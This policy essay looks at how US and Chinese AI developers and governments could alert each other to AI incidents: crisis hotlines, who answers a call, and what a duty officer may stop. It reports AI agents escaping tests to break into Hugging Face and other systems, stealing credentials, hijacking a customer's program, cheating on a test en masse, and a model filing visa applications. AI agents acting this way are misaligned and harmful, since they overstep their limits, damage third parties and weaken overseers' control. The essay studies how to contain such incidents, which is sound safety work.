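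AI incidents have already had victims abroad, and notification has not always been quick. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on 18 June. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Australia is a close American ally, and its prime minister can telephone OpenAI's chief executive. The same timeline includes break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google but lists no Chinese victim, so it is still an inference that an accident could spread from an American developer to a Chinese one, or the other way. The inference seems safe, since the agents targeted systems likely to contain something useful, apparently regardless of country.

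Chinese experts would at least have heard of the problem of loss of control. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren travelled to China in late April 2026 to make the American case about it (*Ahead of Beijing*, 2026). It is easier to tell people "our model did this by itself" if they already think that can happen.

### A runaway agent on other people's machines

An agent can depend on another company by renting its computers, sending requests to its closed model, or running a copy of its open-weight model elsewhere. Whom to call and what they can do depend on which of these the agent is doing.

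If a Chinese developer's agent is running on machines rented from Amazon, Amazon can stop the machines and preserve their contents as evidence. If an American agent is sending requests to one of Moonshot's closed models, Moonshot can block the account. In both cases the caller has to supply something the recipient can search for, such as an account name, an internet address or the exact time of a request, because the recipient may have millions of customers.

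If the agent runs on a downloaded open-weight model, the model's developer can only advise, for example on which tools the model handles well or what tends to make it abandon a task. To contain the agent, the caller needs to reach whoever owns the machines it runs on.

The July incident suggests that the quickest company to call is often one whose services the agents are using, rather than their developer. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers but reached Hugging Face through other companies' services. From 9 to 13 July, they kept stolen credentials and attack files in an account at a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They launched the attack from a customer's program that they had hijacked at Modal, which rents out computing power. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's chief technology officer confirmed the hijacking. Modal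 could have shut down the program without knowing anything about OpenAI, and Organization 1 could have suspended the account.

Modal might not have noticed the problem on its own. The agents had taken over one customer's program, and Modal said that its platform and the barriers between customers were intact. The customer was the unknown outsider mentioned in Hugging Face's later correction, so Hugging Face could hardly have called him directly. It could have called Modal, which knows how to reach its customers and can stop a program if they don't respond.

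Cutting off one machine may stop an attack only briefly. Hugging Face described an attacker that worked through many short-lived environments and moved its control system from one public service to another. A cloud provider can close a route in minutes, but the agents may then find another. OpenAI could stop the tests that were producing the agents. The best plan for a victim is therefore to call the cloud provider first, to gain time, and then the developer, if the victim can identify it.

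Companies such as Google and Alibaba, which train frontier models and also rent out computers, would need only one desk for both calls. Anthropic and DeepSeek are mainly developers. A contact list of only developers would leave out Modal and Organization 1, the two outside companies best placed to interrupt the attack in July.

A call to the other company could also miss the people running the model. Google's model broke into three companies in May 2026 during a test run by a security startup called Irregular, which was also behind the test in which one of Meta's models hacked a company. A call to Google's emergency desk would have reached someone who then had to call Irregular. Google would still belong on the list, but its desk would need to know who is testing its models at any given time.

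### Stolen or leaked weights

Suppose thieves steal the weights of an unreleased Anthropic model and copy them to rented machines in China. If Anthropic calls the cloud provider before the thieves make more copies, the provider might be able to contain the theft completely by stopping those machines and sealing their disks.

A call to DeepSeek would help much less in this case, because DeepSeek has no control over another company's cloud and couldn't stop a copy of the model from running there. Its staff could still usefully check whether anyone at DeepSeek had downloaded the model, and warn Anthropic if someone offered it to them.

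If the thieves publish the weights, Anthropic should call the site hosting them. It could send the site a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code calculated from their contents, and the site could search for matching uploads and remove them. This finds only exact copies, because changing a single number in a file changes its fingerprint. To catch altered copies, the site would also need to look for models that resemble the stolen one, which takes longer and produces false alarms.

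There is little public evidence about how quickly a hosting site would have to remove a frontier model's weights to contain their spread. The closest case is a Hugging Face page that posed as an official OpenAI release, delivered password-stealing software, and became the site's top trending entry in 2026. Hugging Face removed it after the security firm HiddenLayer reported it, but by then it had reached an estimated 244,000 users, according to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026). A frontier model's weights would probably spread more slowly than that software, because they take far longer to download and few people have the hardware to run them. But removing the page would not delete copies that people had already downloaded.

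Once a leaked model has been widely downloaded, a call can no longer contain the leak, because anyone with a complete copy can upload it again. Cloud providers might still help a little, since most people who want to run a very large model have to rent machines. But a provider cannot easily tell which model a customer is running without looking inside the customer's files, and many customers would object to that. At that stage Anthropic would do better to say publicly what the model can do, since a public warning would reach more defenders than a private call to one company in Beijing.

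### A dangerous flaw in the other firm's model

Here the developer is nearly always the right company to call. Suppose researchers at Alibaba find a simple phrase that makes an American model explain how to culture a dangerous virus. If the model is closed, its developer can block the phrase, retrain the model or withdraw that version, and every customer gets the change at once. If Americans find the same flaw in an open-weight Qwen model, Alibaba can publish a corrected version and write to the large users it knows of. But it can't change copies that people have already downloaded, and those who want the dangerous answer will keep them.

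None of the July disclosures concerned a flaw in another developer's model, but one shows how a company might report such a flaw. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog about a vulnerability in JFrog's software, which OpenAI's agents had compromised. After the incident OpenAI reported several more vulnerabilities, helped JFrog reproduce them and checked that the patches worked. OpenAI made the reports privately, and JFrog fixed the software before the details were public. Software companies have handled vulnerabilities this way for decades, usually through a mailbox for security reports.

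A mailbox may be enough for flaws in AI models too, since most can wait until the next working day. An emergency desk that receives every minor jailbreak will soon stop treating its messages as emergencies. A flaw is urgent when someone is already using it or it is about to become public. Even then, a precise description of the flaw also tells the reader how to exploit it, a problem that doesn't arise when reporting a hijacked account. The Alibaba researchers might want to say at first only that they have found something serious, and send the phrase itself once they know who is reading.

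Calls of this kind would also have the fewest faster alternatives. A cloud provider can stop a runaway agent without the developer's help, but only the developer can change a closed model. If the flaw is in an open-weight model, the companies that run it at scale can add their own filters, so it might make sense to call them too.

### How much an early call is worth

How much an early call helps depends on how fast the problem grows and how much of it the company receiving the call can find. Suppose 10 copies of an agent are running on rented machines, and the number of copies doubles every 6 hours because each one keeps renting more machines. After *t* hours there are 10 × 2^(*t*/6) copies, or about 11 after 1 hour, 25 after 8 hours and 2,560 after 48 hours.

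The three times are meant to represent a direct call to someone on duty, a message that waits until the office opens, and a channel that needs two days' notice, like the telephone link between the two countries' defence ministries. The delay matters much less when growth is slower.

| Copies double every | After 1 hour | After 8 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 11 | 25 | 2,560 |
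| 12 hours | 11 | 16 | 160 |
| 24 hours | 10 | 13 | 40 |

If the number of copies doubles every 24 hours, waiting until the office opens adds two or three copies, and a cloud provider could probably deal with all 40 even after two days. If it doubles every 6 hours, a company that waits two days has 2,560 copies to find, more than 200 times as many as one that calls in the first hour. Real growth would slow at some point, when the agents ran out of money or machines, so 2,560 is better treated as an illustration of how quickly copies could multiply than as a forecast.

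All of this assumes that the recipient can find the copies. If it finds nine in ten of the 25 that exist after 8 hours, two or three survive, and at the same rate of growth there are 25 again about 20 hours later. If it finds only half, there are 25 again after 6 hours. In general, a partial shutdown delays growth by the doubling time multiplied by log₂(1/*m*), where *m* is the share of copies the recipient missed. If it can't find any, *m* is 1 and the call causes no delay, however early it comes. Finding nine in ten after 48 hours would leave 256 copies, about ten times as many as there were at hour 8 before any shutdown.

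A search for the agents would quite likely miss a few. OpenAI was searching its own computers, with its own records and every reason to be thorough. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but six days later it found and shut down another version. A cloud provider looking for someone else's agents among its customers would find this harder.

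Even after someone answers the call, containing the emergency can take hours. OpenAI's decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later, or almost one full doubling in the example. OpenAI has since promised to decide in advance who may order such a stop.

Delay can be harmful even if an agent never copies itself. In July, by Willison's account, the agents went from a foothold on one Hugging Face machine to administrator control of whole groups of machines in under 13 hours. Of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed, 7,677 took place on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents obtained secrets from the first Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC that morning. If someone had noticed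 immediately and asked for a call with 48 hours' notice, the two companies would have spoken early on 13 July, nearly four hours after the agents had downloaded Hugging Face's private code.

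## How company contacts would fit with government crisis lines

The 48-hour wait is a rule of one military telephone link between Washington and Beijing. Governments have also built lines that carry a message within minutes, so a call between companies would not always be faster than an official one. The speed of an official line also depends on who staffs it and whether the other government answers, which China has several times chosen not to do. Companies' advantage in expertise is more likely to last than their advantage in speed, because officials on any line have to get their facts about a runaway agent from the company that built it.

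### Government lines that have worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and translate one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following year the two governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It carried text, although it is popularly imagined as a red telephone. Text let leaders choose their words, and each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the other. Operators at both ends worked around the clock and exchanged test messages every hour, so they would probably discover a fault before a crisis began.

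The line proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet commanders could have mistaken the aircraft for the start of an American intervention. President Johnson used the line to explain why they were flying, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied the same day that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. A developer whose agent had broken into a foreign company would likewise want to explain that the break-in was not an attack. But Johnson could vouch for the aircraft because he commanded them, and a president would not have that control over an agent that had escaped from a company's test.

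The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow opened in 1988, handle more routine messages. Their staff exchange notices in fixed formats, for example about planned missile launches, without needing to involve leaders. Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty of 2010, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices. Because duty officers use the system regularly, they know that the equipment works and that someone at the other end reads the messages. logogram notes that a State Department official runs the American centre with a senior military officer as deputy, and suggests that an AI centre could pair a diplomat with someone from CAISI, the government's AI testing body.

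Some of this traffic has continued even when relations were very bad. When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, it stopped sending the treaty's notices but said it would still announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Those announcements did not depend on New START, and both governments had a strong interest in not mistaking a test for an attack.

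The two governments also agreed in 2013 to use the centres for cyber incidents. Technical teams would exchange data about malicious software, the centres would carry formal questions about an attack, and a secure voice line would connect the White House and the Kremlin in a crisis. In October 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea, the Obama administration used the centres to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The message arrived, but its effect is hard to determine. This division of labour is still a useful model for AI, with company contacts exchanging technical data and officials handling formal questions and crisis calls.

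### Calls that China did not answer

The American record with Beijing is worse. The two presidents have had a direct line since 1998. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three people, calls on the line went unanswered, according to logogram's essay. President Clinton reached Jiang Zemin about a week later. Calls again went unanswered in April 2001, when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan island, where China held the plane's crew of 24 for eleven days. Kimmel adds that China pulled back from other contacts after both events.

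The defence ministries agreed on their own telephone link in 2008. It requires 48 hours' notice, which suits scheduled conversations between ministers, whose staff want time to prepare. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues as well as talks on climate change. It did not formally suspend the telephone link, although Elmgren and Koh judge in their logogram essay that the cancellations made it unusable in practice. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart over the link, but China's military did not connect the call.

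The United States and China agreed to create a cyber hotline during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2015. The two governments promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, such as preserving evidence on a server, and officials could use the hotline to complain when a request went unanswered. The hotline is the closest precedent for handling an AI emergency that crosses the border, but there is little public evidence of how well it worked. The first Trump administration replaced the accompanying dialogue with another, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed. The two governments had also pledged not to support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain, a pledge Kimmel describes as short-lived and unenforceable.

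China has taken some American calls. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, called his counterpart to say that none was coming, and called again in January 2021, after the riot at the US Capitol. He later told the Senate that his task was to calm the situation. Milley had time to prepare, and his counterpart presumably wanted the reassurance. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, by contrast, an American president or cabinet secretary was calling about an event that China blamed on the United States or found embarrassing.

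A Chinese defence ministry spokesman said China refused Austin's call because the United States, by shooting down the balloon, had failed to create a suitable atmosphere for talks. The refusal was thus partly a protest, and Elmgren and Koh interpret the silence of 2022 the same way.

Outside observers have offered two other explanations. One is that Chinese officials cannot say anything until the leadership has settled its position, so an officer who answers early in a crisis has nothing to tell the caller. The other is that China does not want to make close encounters safer, because American pilots may fly closer to the Chinese coast if they know a phone call can keep a collision from escalating.

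These explanations don't apply equally to AI. A protest makes sense when one government has done something to the other, but much less when an agent has escaped from a test into a Chinese company's servers, because the protest would mostly hurt that company. The seat-belt argument also seems weaker, since there are no flights to deter, though China might still worry that an easy apology would make American developers careless about their tests. The delay in settling a position is the most troubling explanation, because it could affect companies too. An employee at Alibaba might well prefer to say nothing to an American developer until she knows what officials in Beijing think.

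Kimmel fears that the 2023 call could foreshadow a hotline going unused in a politically sensitive AI incident. That seems right if officials already suspect an attack when the call comes. Companies therefore have a reason to talk early, while everyone who knows about the event may still think it is a technical fault.

### The AI channel agreed in 2026

The new government channel grew out of a dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to start in Beijing in May 2026. According to Xiao, the two governments had not held official talks on AI since meeting in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander call that meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

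Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives a possible reason for the difference. China seemed to treat the earlier dialogue partly as a way to steady relations, as it had once treated climate talks, while the Americans came mainly to discuss national security and technology governance. Chinese technical bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration, played a supporting role. If the same kinds of officials staffed the incident channel, an American specialist might have to explain a technical problem, such as a stolen access key, to a diplomat.

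Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side in 2026, and Chen described the September talks as the first official talks of Trump's second term to deal only with AI. In Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. The American trade representative said export controls on AI chips were not part of the talks. China's official summary mentioned AI-related issues but did not address the proposal.

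Bessent then said that the two sides had agreed on a formal mechanism with an emergency hotline. On 24 September, four days after the proposal, a *New York Times* reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm it. Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线* (2026) reports that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred her to what China had already published about the trade talks and advised her to put specific questions to the responsible department, which he didn't name. The ministry would not say publicly whether the hotline existed, though it may simply not have wanted to speak for the officials who negotiate on trade.

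Both governments confirmed the channel after Xi's visit to Washington, in statements quoted by ChinaTechNews. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used almost the same words but wrote "AI" instead of "SI" throughout. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text placed it "in November 2026".

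"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so an outsider could conclude that the channel covers only machines that do not exist yet. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese government still used the old term in its own text a day later. The difference is probably harmless as long as both sides mean the same systems, but a duty officer who receives a message about an "SI incident" should not have to guess which systems the term covers.

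The summit also produced a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, which Wu describes separately from the AI channel. Keeping the two separate could be useful because news of an accident at a civilian developer would not have to pass through defence ministries, whose contacts China has been quick to cut.

On 10 November Bessent described the channel to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he called it a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), a report for China's state news agency, covered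 his remarks on the dialogue but not those on the channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for humans to stay in control of the technology, but it doesn't mention the incident channel. The next day Bessent named an understanding on military AI as one of the trip's main achievements. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says both leaders want a human involved in any major military operation. That could make one kind of accident less likely, but it doesn't create a point of contact for emergencies.

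As of early December 2026, neither government has announced that the channel is working or when it will start. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the public statements left out who would staff the channel, which incidents would count and what either side should do after an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical event for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two sides might begin by sharing limited, nonsensitive technical information.

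The threshold for using the channel is important for companies. In September Bessent spoke of national security events, but in November he spoke of serious incidents, which could include much more. It is unclear whether July's break-in at Hugging Face would have met either test, since the agents stole data but hurt nobody. If officials choose a high threshold, the channel will carry few messages and its staff will get little practice, while a low one might keep them busy forwarding reports about hijacked accounts.

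The two sides may already share some common ground on the threshold. Elmgren and Koh point out that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, so Chinese officials have at least begun to treat them as emergencies. Kimmel is more doubtful that the two sides share a vocabulary. When Xi asks for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean that it should protect its users, or that China should not depend on foreign technology. A Chinese official could in good faith classify the sudden withdrawal of an American model as a security incident, while his counterpart in Washington saw only a business decision.

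The role of companies is also unsettled, since neither official text mentions them, but officials could hardly run the channel without them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action. An agency that lacks those skills would have to rely on a developer for them, perhaps the one whose model caused the emergency.

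Former officials polled by Kimmel did not expect much from government talks on AI safety. Seven Americans who had taken part in official dialogues with China rated twelve possible topics and gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. Six people from unofficial AI dialogues were more hopeful on nearly every topic. The poll was very small, and most of the thirteen respondents came from Kimmel's own professional circle. But companies would largely have to do the technical work of closing security holes, one of the two topics the former officials thought feasible.

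### Three routes for a warning

Suppose engineers at Alibaba find an unknown AI agent on the company's servers at 3 a.m., and traces suggest it belongs to OpenAI. They have a server name, a stolen access key and a list of times, and they want OpenAI to stop the agent. They could ask the two governments to relay the message, call OpenAI while each company copies in its own government, or call OpenAI first and tell officials afterwards.

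When the message is relayed through the two governments, Alibaba reports the break-in to a Chinese agency, probably the Cyberspace Administration. An official there decides whether the break-in is serious enough to report abroad and may have to consult the foreign ministry. Someone in Beijing then sends the message to Washington, where a duty officer reads it, perhaps asks CAISI what it means, and contacts OpenAI. OpenAI searches its records, and its answer returns by the same route.

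Even in this simple version, the message changes hands three times on the way out and the answer three times on the way back. If each handover takes an hour, Alibaba waits six hours, plus however long OpenAI needs for its search. An agent whose copies double every six hours would have gone from 10 copies to 20 by then. A follow-up question would take another six hours, and there would then be 40 copies. If the duty officers on both sides are awake and know whom to call, each handover might realistically take ten minutes, and all six would take an hour.

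Messages can also be delayed or garbled at each handover. Suppose, for illustration, that each handover has a 90 per cent chance of passing the message on promptly and correctly. A question and its answer would then have about a 53 per cent chance (0.9⁶) of getting through the relay's six handovers, and an 81 per cent chance (0.9²) of getting through the two in a direct call. If Alibaba used both routes and they failed independently, at least one would work about 91 per cent of the time. The benefit of a second route would be smaller in practice, because a quarrel between the governments could block both at once.

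Officials can preserve technical detail by forwarding the engineers' records unchanged, but they are more likely to lose it when they summarise. For example, Beijing time is eight hours ahead of UTC, which many server logs use. If a diplomat leaves out the time zone, OpenAI may search logs from the wrong hours and report in good faith that it found nothing. An engineer on the phone would quickly clarify which time zone was meant.

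The relay is the best way to keep a government's statements consistent, because the officials who speak to the other capital know what has gone through the channel. But it cannot correct a company's mistake. If a Chinese official had asked through Washington about July's attack before OpenAI discovered its own role, the American government might have put its authority behind the company's sincere but mistaken denial.

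The relay would probably stop working in a diplomatic freeze. The AI channel came out of trade negotiations, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) notes that the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. Beijing suspended climate talks over a visit to Taiwan, so it could presumably ignore an AI alert over a tariff or new chip restrictions. Missile notices between Washington and Moscow have been more reliable, but those governments had decades of practice.

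In a copied call, Alibaba's engineers would telephone OpenAI's emergency desk and follow up in writing with the server name, the key and the times. Alibaba would send the same text to the Cyberspace Administration, and OpenAI would send it to CAISI. Each company would report only to its own government, so Alibaba would not have to report directly to Washington, which it would probably refuse to do.

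OpenAI can begin its search within minutes, and its engineers can ask questions as they go. Meanwhile, the officials at both ends of the government channel receive the same facts in the same words, so if He Lifeng telephones Bessent an hour later, both can rely on those facts instead of rumour.

All this depends on whether copying officials means just sending them the text or also waiting for their approval. Sending it takes the companies about a minute. Waiting for approval turns the call into a relay with two extra participants. Even if officials can't block a message, employees may write more cautiously when they know that a government will read every word, and a lawyer may want to see the message first. A fixed template would help because it would leave less to argue about during an emergency.

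In a diplomatic freeze, the companies could keep talking even if the officials copied on their exchanges did nothing. This would be awkward but better than silence. But one government might tell its companies to stop calling, and officials would easily notice the calls because they are copied on them.

In a **company-first call**, Alibaba calls OpenAI, OpenAI stops the agent, and both companies inform their governments afterwards, perhaps within the hour or the next morning. Nobody has to write a message to officials while the agent is still running. This saves only a few minutes compared with the copied call, since a colleague can send the copies while the engineers talk.

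The risk of contradiction is highest in the hours before the governments know what happened. Chinese security officials might spot the break-in on their own and conclude that American spies were responsible. A spokesman could accuse Washington in public while an OpenAI engineer was apologising to Alibaba in private. Once the apology came out, some officials in Beijing would ask why a Chinese company had been discussing an attack on China with an American one. Employees at Alibaba can foresee that question, which might discourage them from calling.

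On paper, the company-first call would be the most likely to survive a freeze, because it needs no official to act during the emergency. There is little evidence of how it would work in practice. The episodes of 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023 all involved officials, and a security engineer at a private company is in a different position from a general. But the engineer works under the same government, and her managers may decide that silence is safer for the company.

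| | Relay through governments | Copied call | Company-first call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | An hour at best, possibly days | Minutes, unless officials must approve | Minutes |
| Technical accuracy | Good if officials forward the records unchanged, but questions are slow | High | High |
| Contradictory messages | Least likely | Unlikely, since both governments get the same text | Most likely, until the governments know |
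| Diplomatic freeze | Probably fails | May continue unless a government forbids it | May continue unless a company is afraid to answer |

The copied call seems the best default. It is nearly as fast as the company-first call, and it protects the employees who make it from suspicion of going behind their government's back. The company-first call is worth keeping for narrow, urgent requests that reveal little, such as a request to revoke a stolen key. Officials should handle anything about a state's intentions or its military systems. They would also have to step in when a company cannot find its counterpart or gets no answer, so the government channel remains necessary even if every developer appoints a contact.

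### Could private calls undercut official ones?

A diplomat might object that the copied call still lets companies speak too soon. Suppose OpenAI tells Alibaba that a break-in was an accident, and two days later American investigators discover that a criminal had hijacked the agent. Washington would then have to withdraw an American explanation that Beijing had already received. OpenAI would also have an interest in describing the event as small and under control, and Chinese officials might hear its first account before anyone in the American government had checked it.

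The companies can reduce this danger by limiting what their staff may say. An OpenAI engineer can confirm that an account belongs to OpenAI, that she has suspended it and that the search continues. She doesn't need to explain why the agent attacked, and she should not say what the American government knew or intended. Her statement about the account will remain true even if investigators later find a hijacker. Elmgren and Koh would also keep blame and attribution out of the government channel, so company and government messages could follow the same rule.

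Mistakes would still happen, but officials already face this problem without company contacts. Governments will often learn about AI incidents from a company's blog or a newspaper, whatever channel they build. A company message copied to them would at least arrive earlier and contain something they could check.

A more serious worry is that Beijing might come to prefer the private calls. They would let Chinese officials learn what had happened without answering Washington, accepting any obligation or admitting anything in return. The official line could then fall out of use just as the two governments were getting it started. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) take the opposite approach in *Before the first AI crisis*, calling for "a habit of talking" between the two capitals.

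Regular use is the best protection for the official line. If officials exchange test messages and minor notices every week, as the staff of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers do, they have reasons to keep the line open that no company can replace. Companies could also agree to tell their counterparts whenever they report an incident to their own government, which would make it harder for either government to pretend it had not heard. Neither step would have made China's military take Austin's call in 2023. But when an official line goes unanswered for political reasons, a company that stays silent to protect that line gains nothing while the agent keeps running.

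## Who would answer, and with what authority

If engineers at Alibaba call OpenAI at 7 p.m. Beijing time in winter about an agent on their servers, it is 3 a.m. in San Francisco. OpenAI needs someone to answer who is awake, understands the problem, knows what they may tell a Chinese company, and can stop the agent. Few employees at any company meet all four conditions. Security incident desk staff come closest, provided their managers have decided in advance what they may stop without asking permission.

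### Four candidates

Large technology companies keep people on call around the clock for security breaches. They can read server logs, and many can suspend an account or revoke a stolen key themselves. They have less practice judging a model's behavior. On-call staff at OpenAI had the right records after the June alert but made the wrong decision. They traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board to move around the company's network and let the test continue, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

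Some misbehaviour doesn't look like a break-in. The first case before the White House's AI task force was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A security officer might reasonably be unsure whether she was responsible for handling such a case.

The head of a safety team would probably understand what was happening. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes around 1,200 agents collaborating on the message board to cheat on their test, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who studies how models cheat could tell a victim what such agents are trying to do and what they will probably try next. But researchers rarely work night shifts, and a safety lead may have no authority over systems outside her own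 team.

Lawyers and policy staff know what the company may tell a foreign competitor and which official should get a copy, but they would be poor at interpreting a list of server names in the middle of the night. They can do most of their work in advance by approving a few standard sentences that the desk may use without waking them.

The chief executive could stop anything and speak for the whole company, but would first have to ask the security desk what was happening. Anything the chief executive then said would be hard to retract. Executives also have commercial reasons to hesitate, because a shutdown annoys customers and delays releases. In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported on executives who had set aside warnings from employees. Staff who have seen that happen may be reluctant to wake an executive, so the security desk should be able to act first and explain afterwards.

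| | Awake at 3 a.m. | Understands the event | May speak without clearance | Can stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security incident desk | Yes, or on call | Break-ins well, model behaviour less well | Only within rules agreed beforehand | Accounts and keys, and more if managers allow it |
| Safety team lead | Probably not | Best of the four | Probably not | Perhaps only her own team's tests |
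| Policy or legal office | Probably not | Poorly | Often | No |
| Chief executive | Only if someone wakes him | After a briefing | Yes | Yes |

Companies differ, and at a small developer one person may fill two of these posts.

### What the desk may stop on its own

Managers could decide what to delegate by comparing the cost of a stop, *C*, with the harm it might prevent, *L*. If *p* is the probability that the warning is correct, stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*L*.

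Suppose pausing one internal test wastes $50,000 of computing time, while letting an attack run until morning would do $5 million of damage. The duty officer should pause the test if she thinks there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the caller is right. If she would have to suspend a public service instead, at a cost of $4 million, she would need to be 80 per cent sure, and nobody can be that sure after one call from a stranger.

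The duty officer should therefore be free to pause an internal test, suspend an account, revoke a key and preserve records. She should have to wake someone senior before withdrawing a model from every customer. The figures are invented, and harm to people is harder to put into the formula than wasted computing time, but the two thresholds are so far apart that better figures would probably lead to the same division of authority. If the senior person has not answered within, say, 20 minutes, the decision should pass to his deputy.

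OpenAI has started to make changes of this kind. In its technical report on the July incident, it promised to decide in advance who may order a stop, as part of a wider plan to centralise and strengthen incident response (OpenAI). Different staff had handled the warnings of May, June and July, and a central team that received all three might have connected them.

The person answering would also have more records to search than in July. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors models across most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. A duty officer who gets a server name from Alibaba should be able to look it up in those records instead of asking colleagues whether they recognize it.

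### The safety teams due by the end of December

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily promised to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The safety teams may give these companies another option for who answers in an emergency.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Under its terms, an internal team at each company checks that the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that someone fixes the faults the team finds. This is closer to an inspector's job than to a duty officer's. The December timetable describes a team that will "monitor model safety", which could mean anything from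 overnight staffing to a weekly meeting.

The new teams would probably serve best as on-call specialists for the emergency desk, since they should know which alarms deserve attention and which systems the company monitors poorly. If they also ran the desk, they would end up inspecting their own work.

The auditors could test the desk by calling it at three in the morning and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can pause a test. The companies also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. That would be a good time to approve the list of things the duty officer may stop. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out many of the machines that a runaway agent might use, are not among the six companies.

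An American duty officer will also have to keep her own government informed. In October the leaders of the task force warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, as Stan reports. However, an engineer at Alibaba who may be willing to send server records to OpenAI may be much less willing if she expects them to go straight into a system that a Pentagon official designed. She would more easily accept the government's copy going to CAISI, the civilian testing body.

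### Who would answer at a Chinese developer

Alibaba and Tencent both run security response centres that take reports of flaws from outside researchers, so either could add an emergency number fairly easily. A younger and smaller firm may have less in place. In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a security company based in New York, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open, but did not know whom to tell. *Wired* reported that they wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find or guess. Nobody replied, but within half an hour someone had locked the database.

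DeepSeek evidently had someone who could understand the warning and act on it quickly, but that person either could not reply or preferred not to. The lack of a reply hardly matters for a leaking database, but if an AI agent had been attacking Wiz, Wiz's researchers would not have known whether to keep calling.

Chinese standards already encourage developers to prepare for emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes guidelines that a national standards committee issued in September 2025 for generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, into ten categories and four levels of severity. Providers should prepare for incidents, monitor continuously, act quickly and review their response afterwards. Under another standard, from April 2025, they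 should have a mechanism for responding rapidly to new emergencies.

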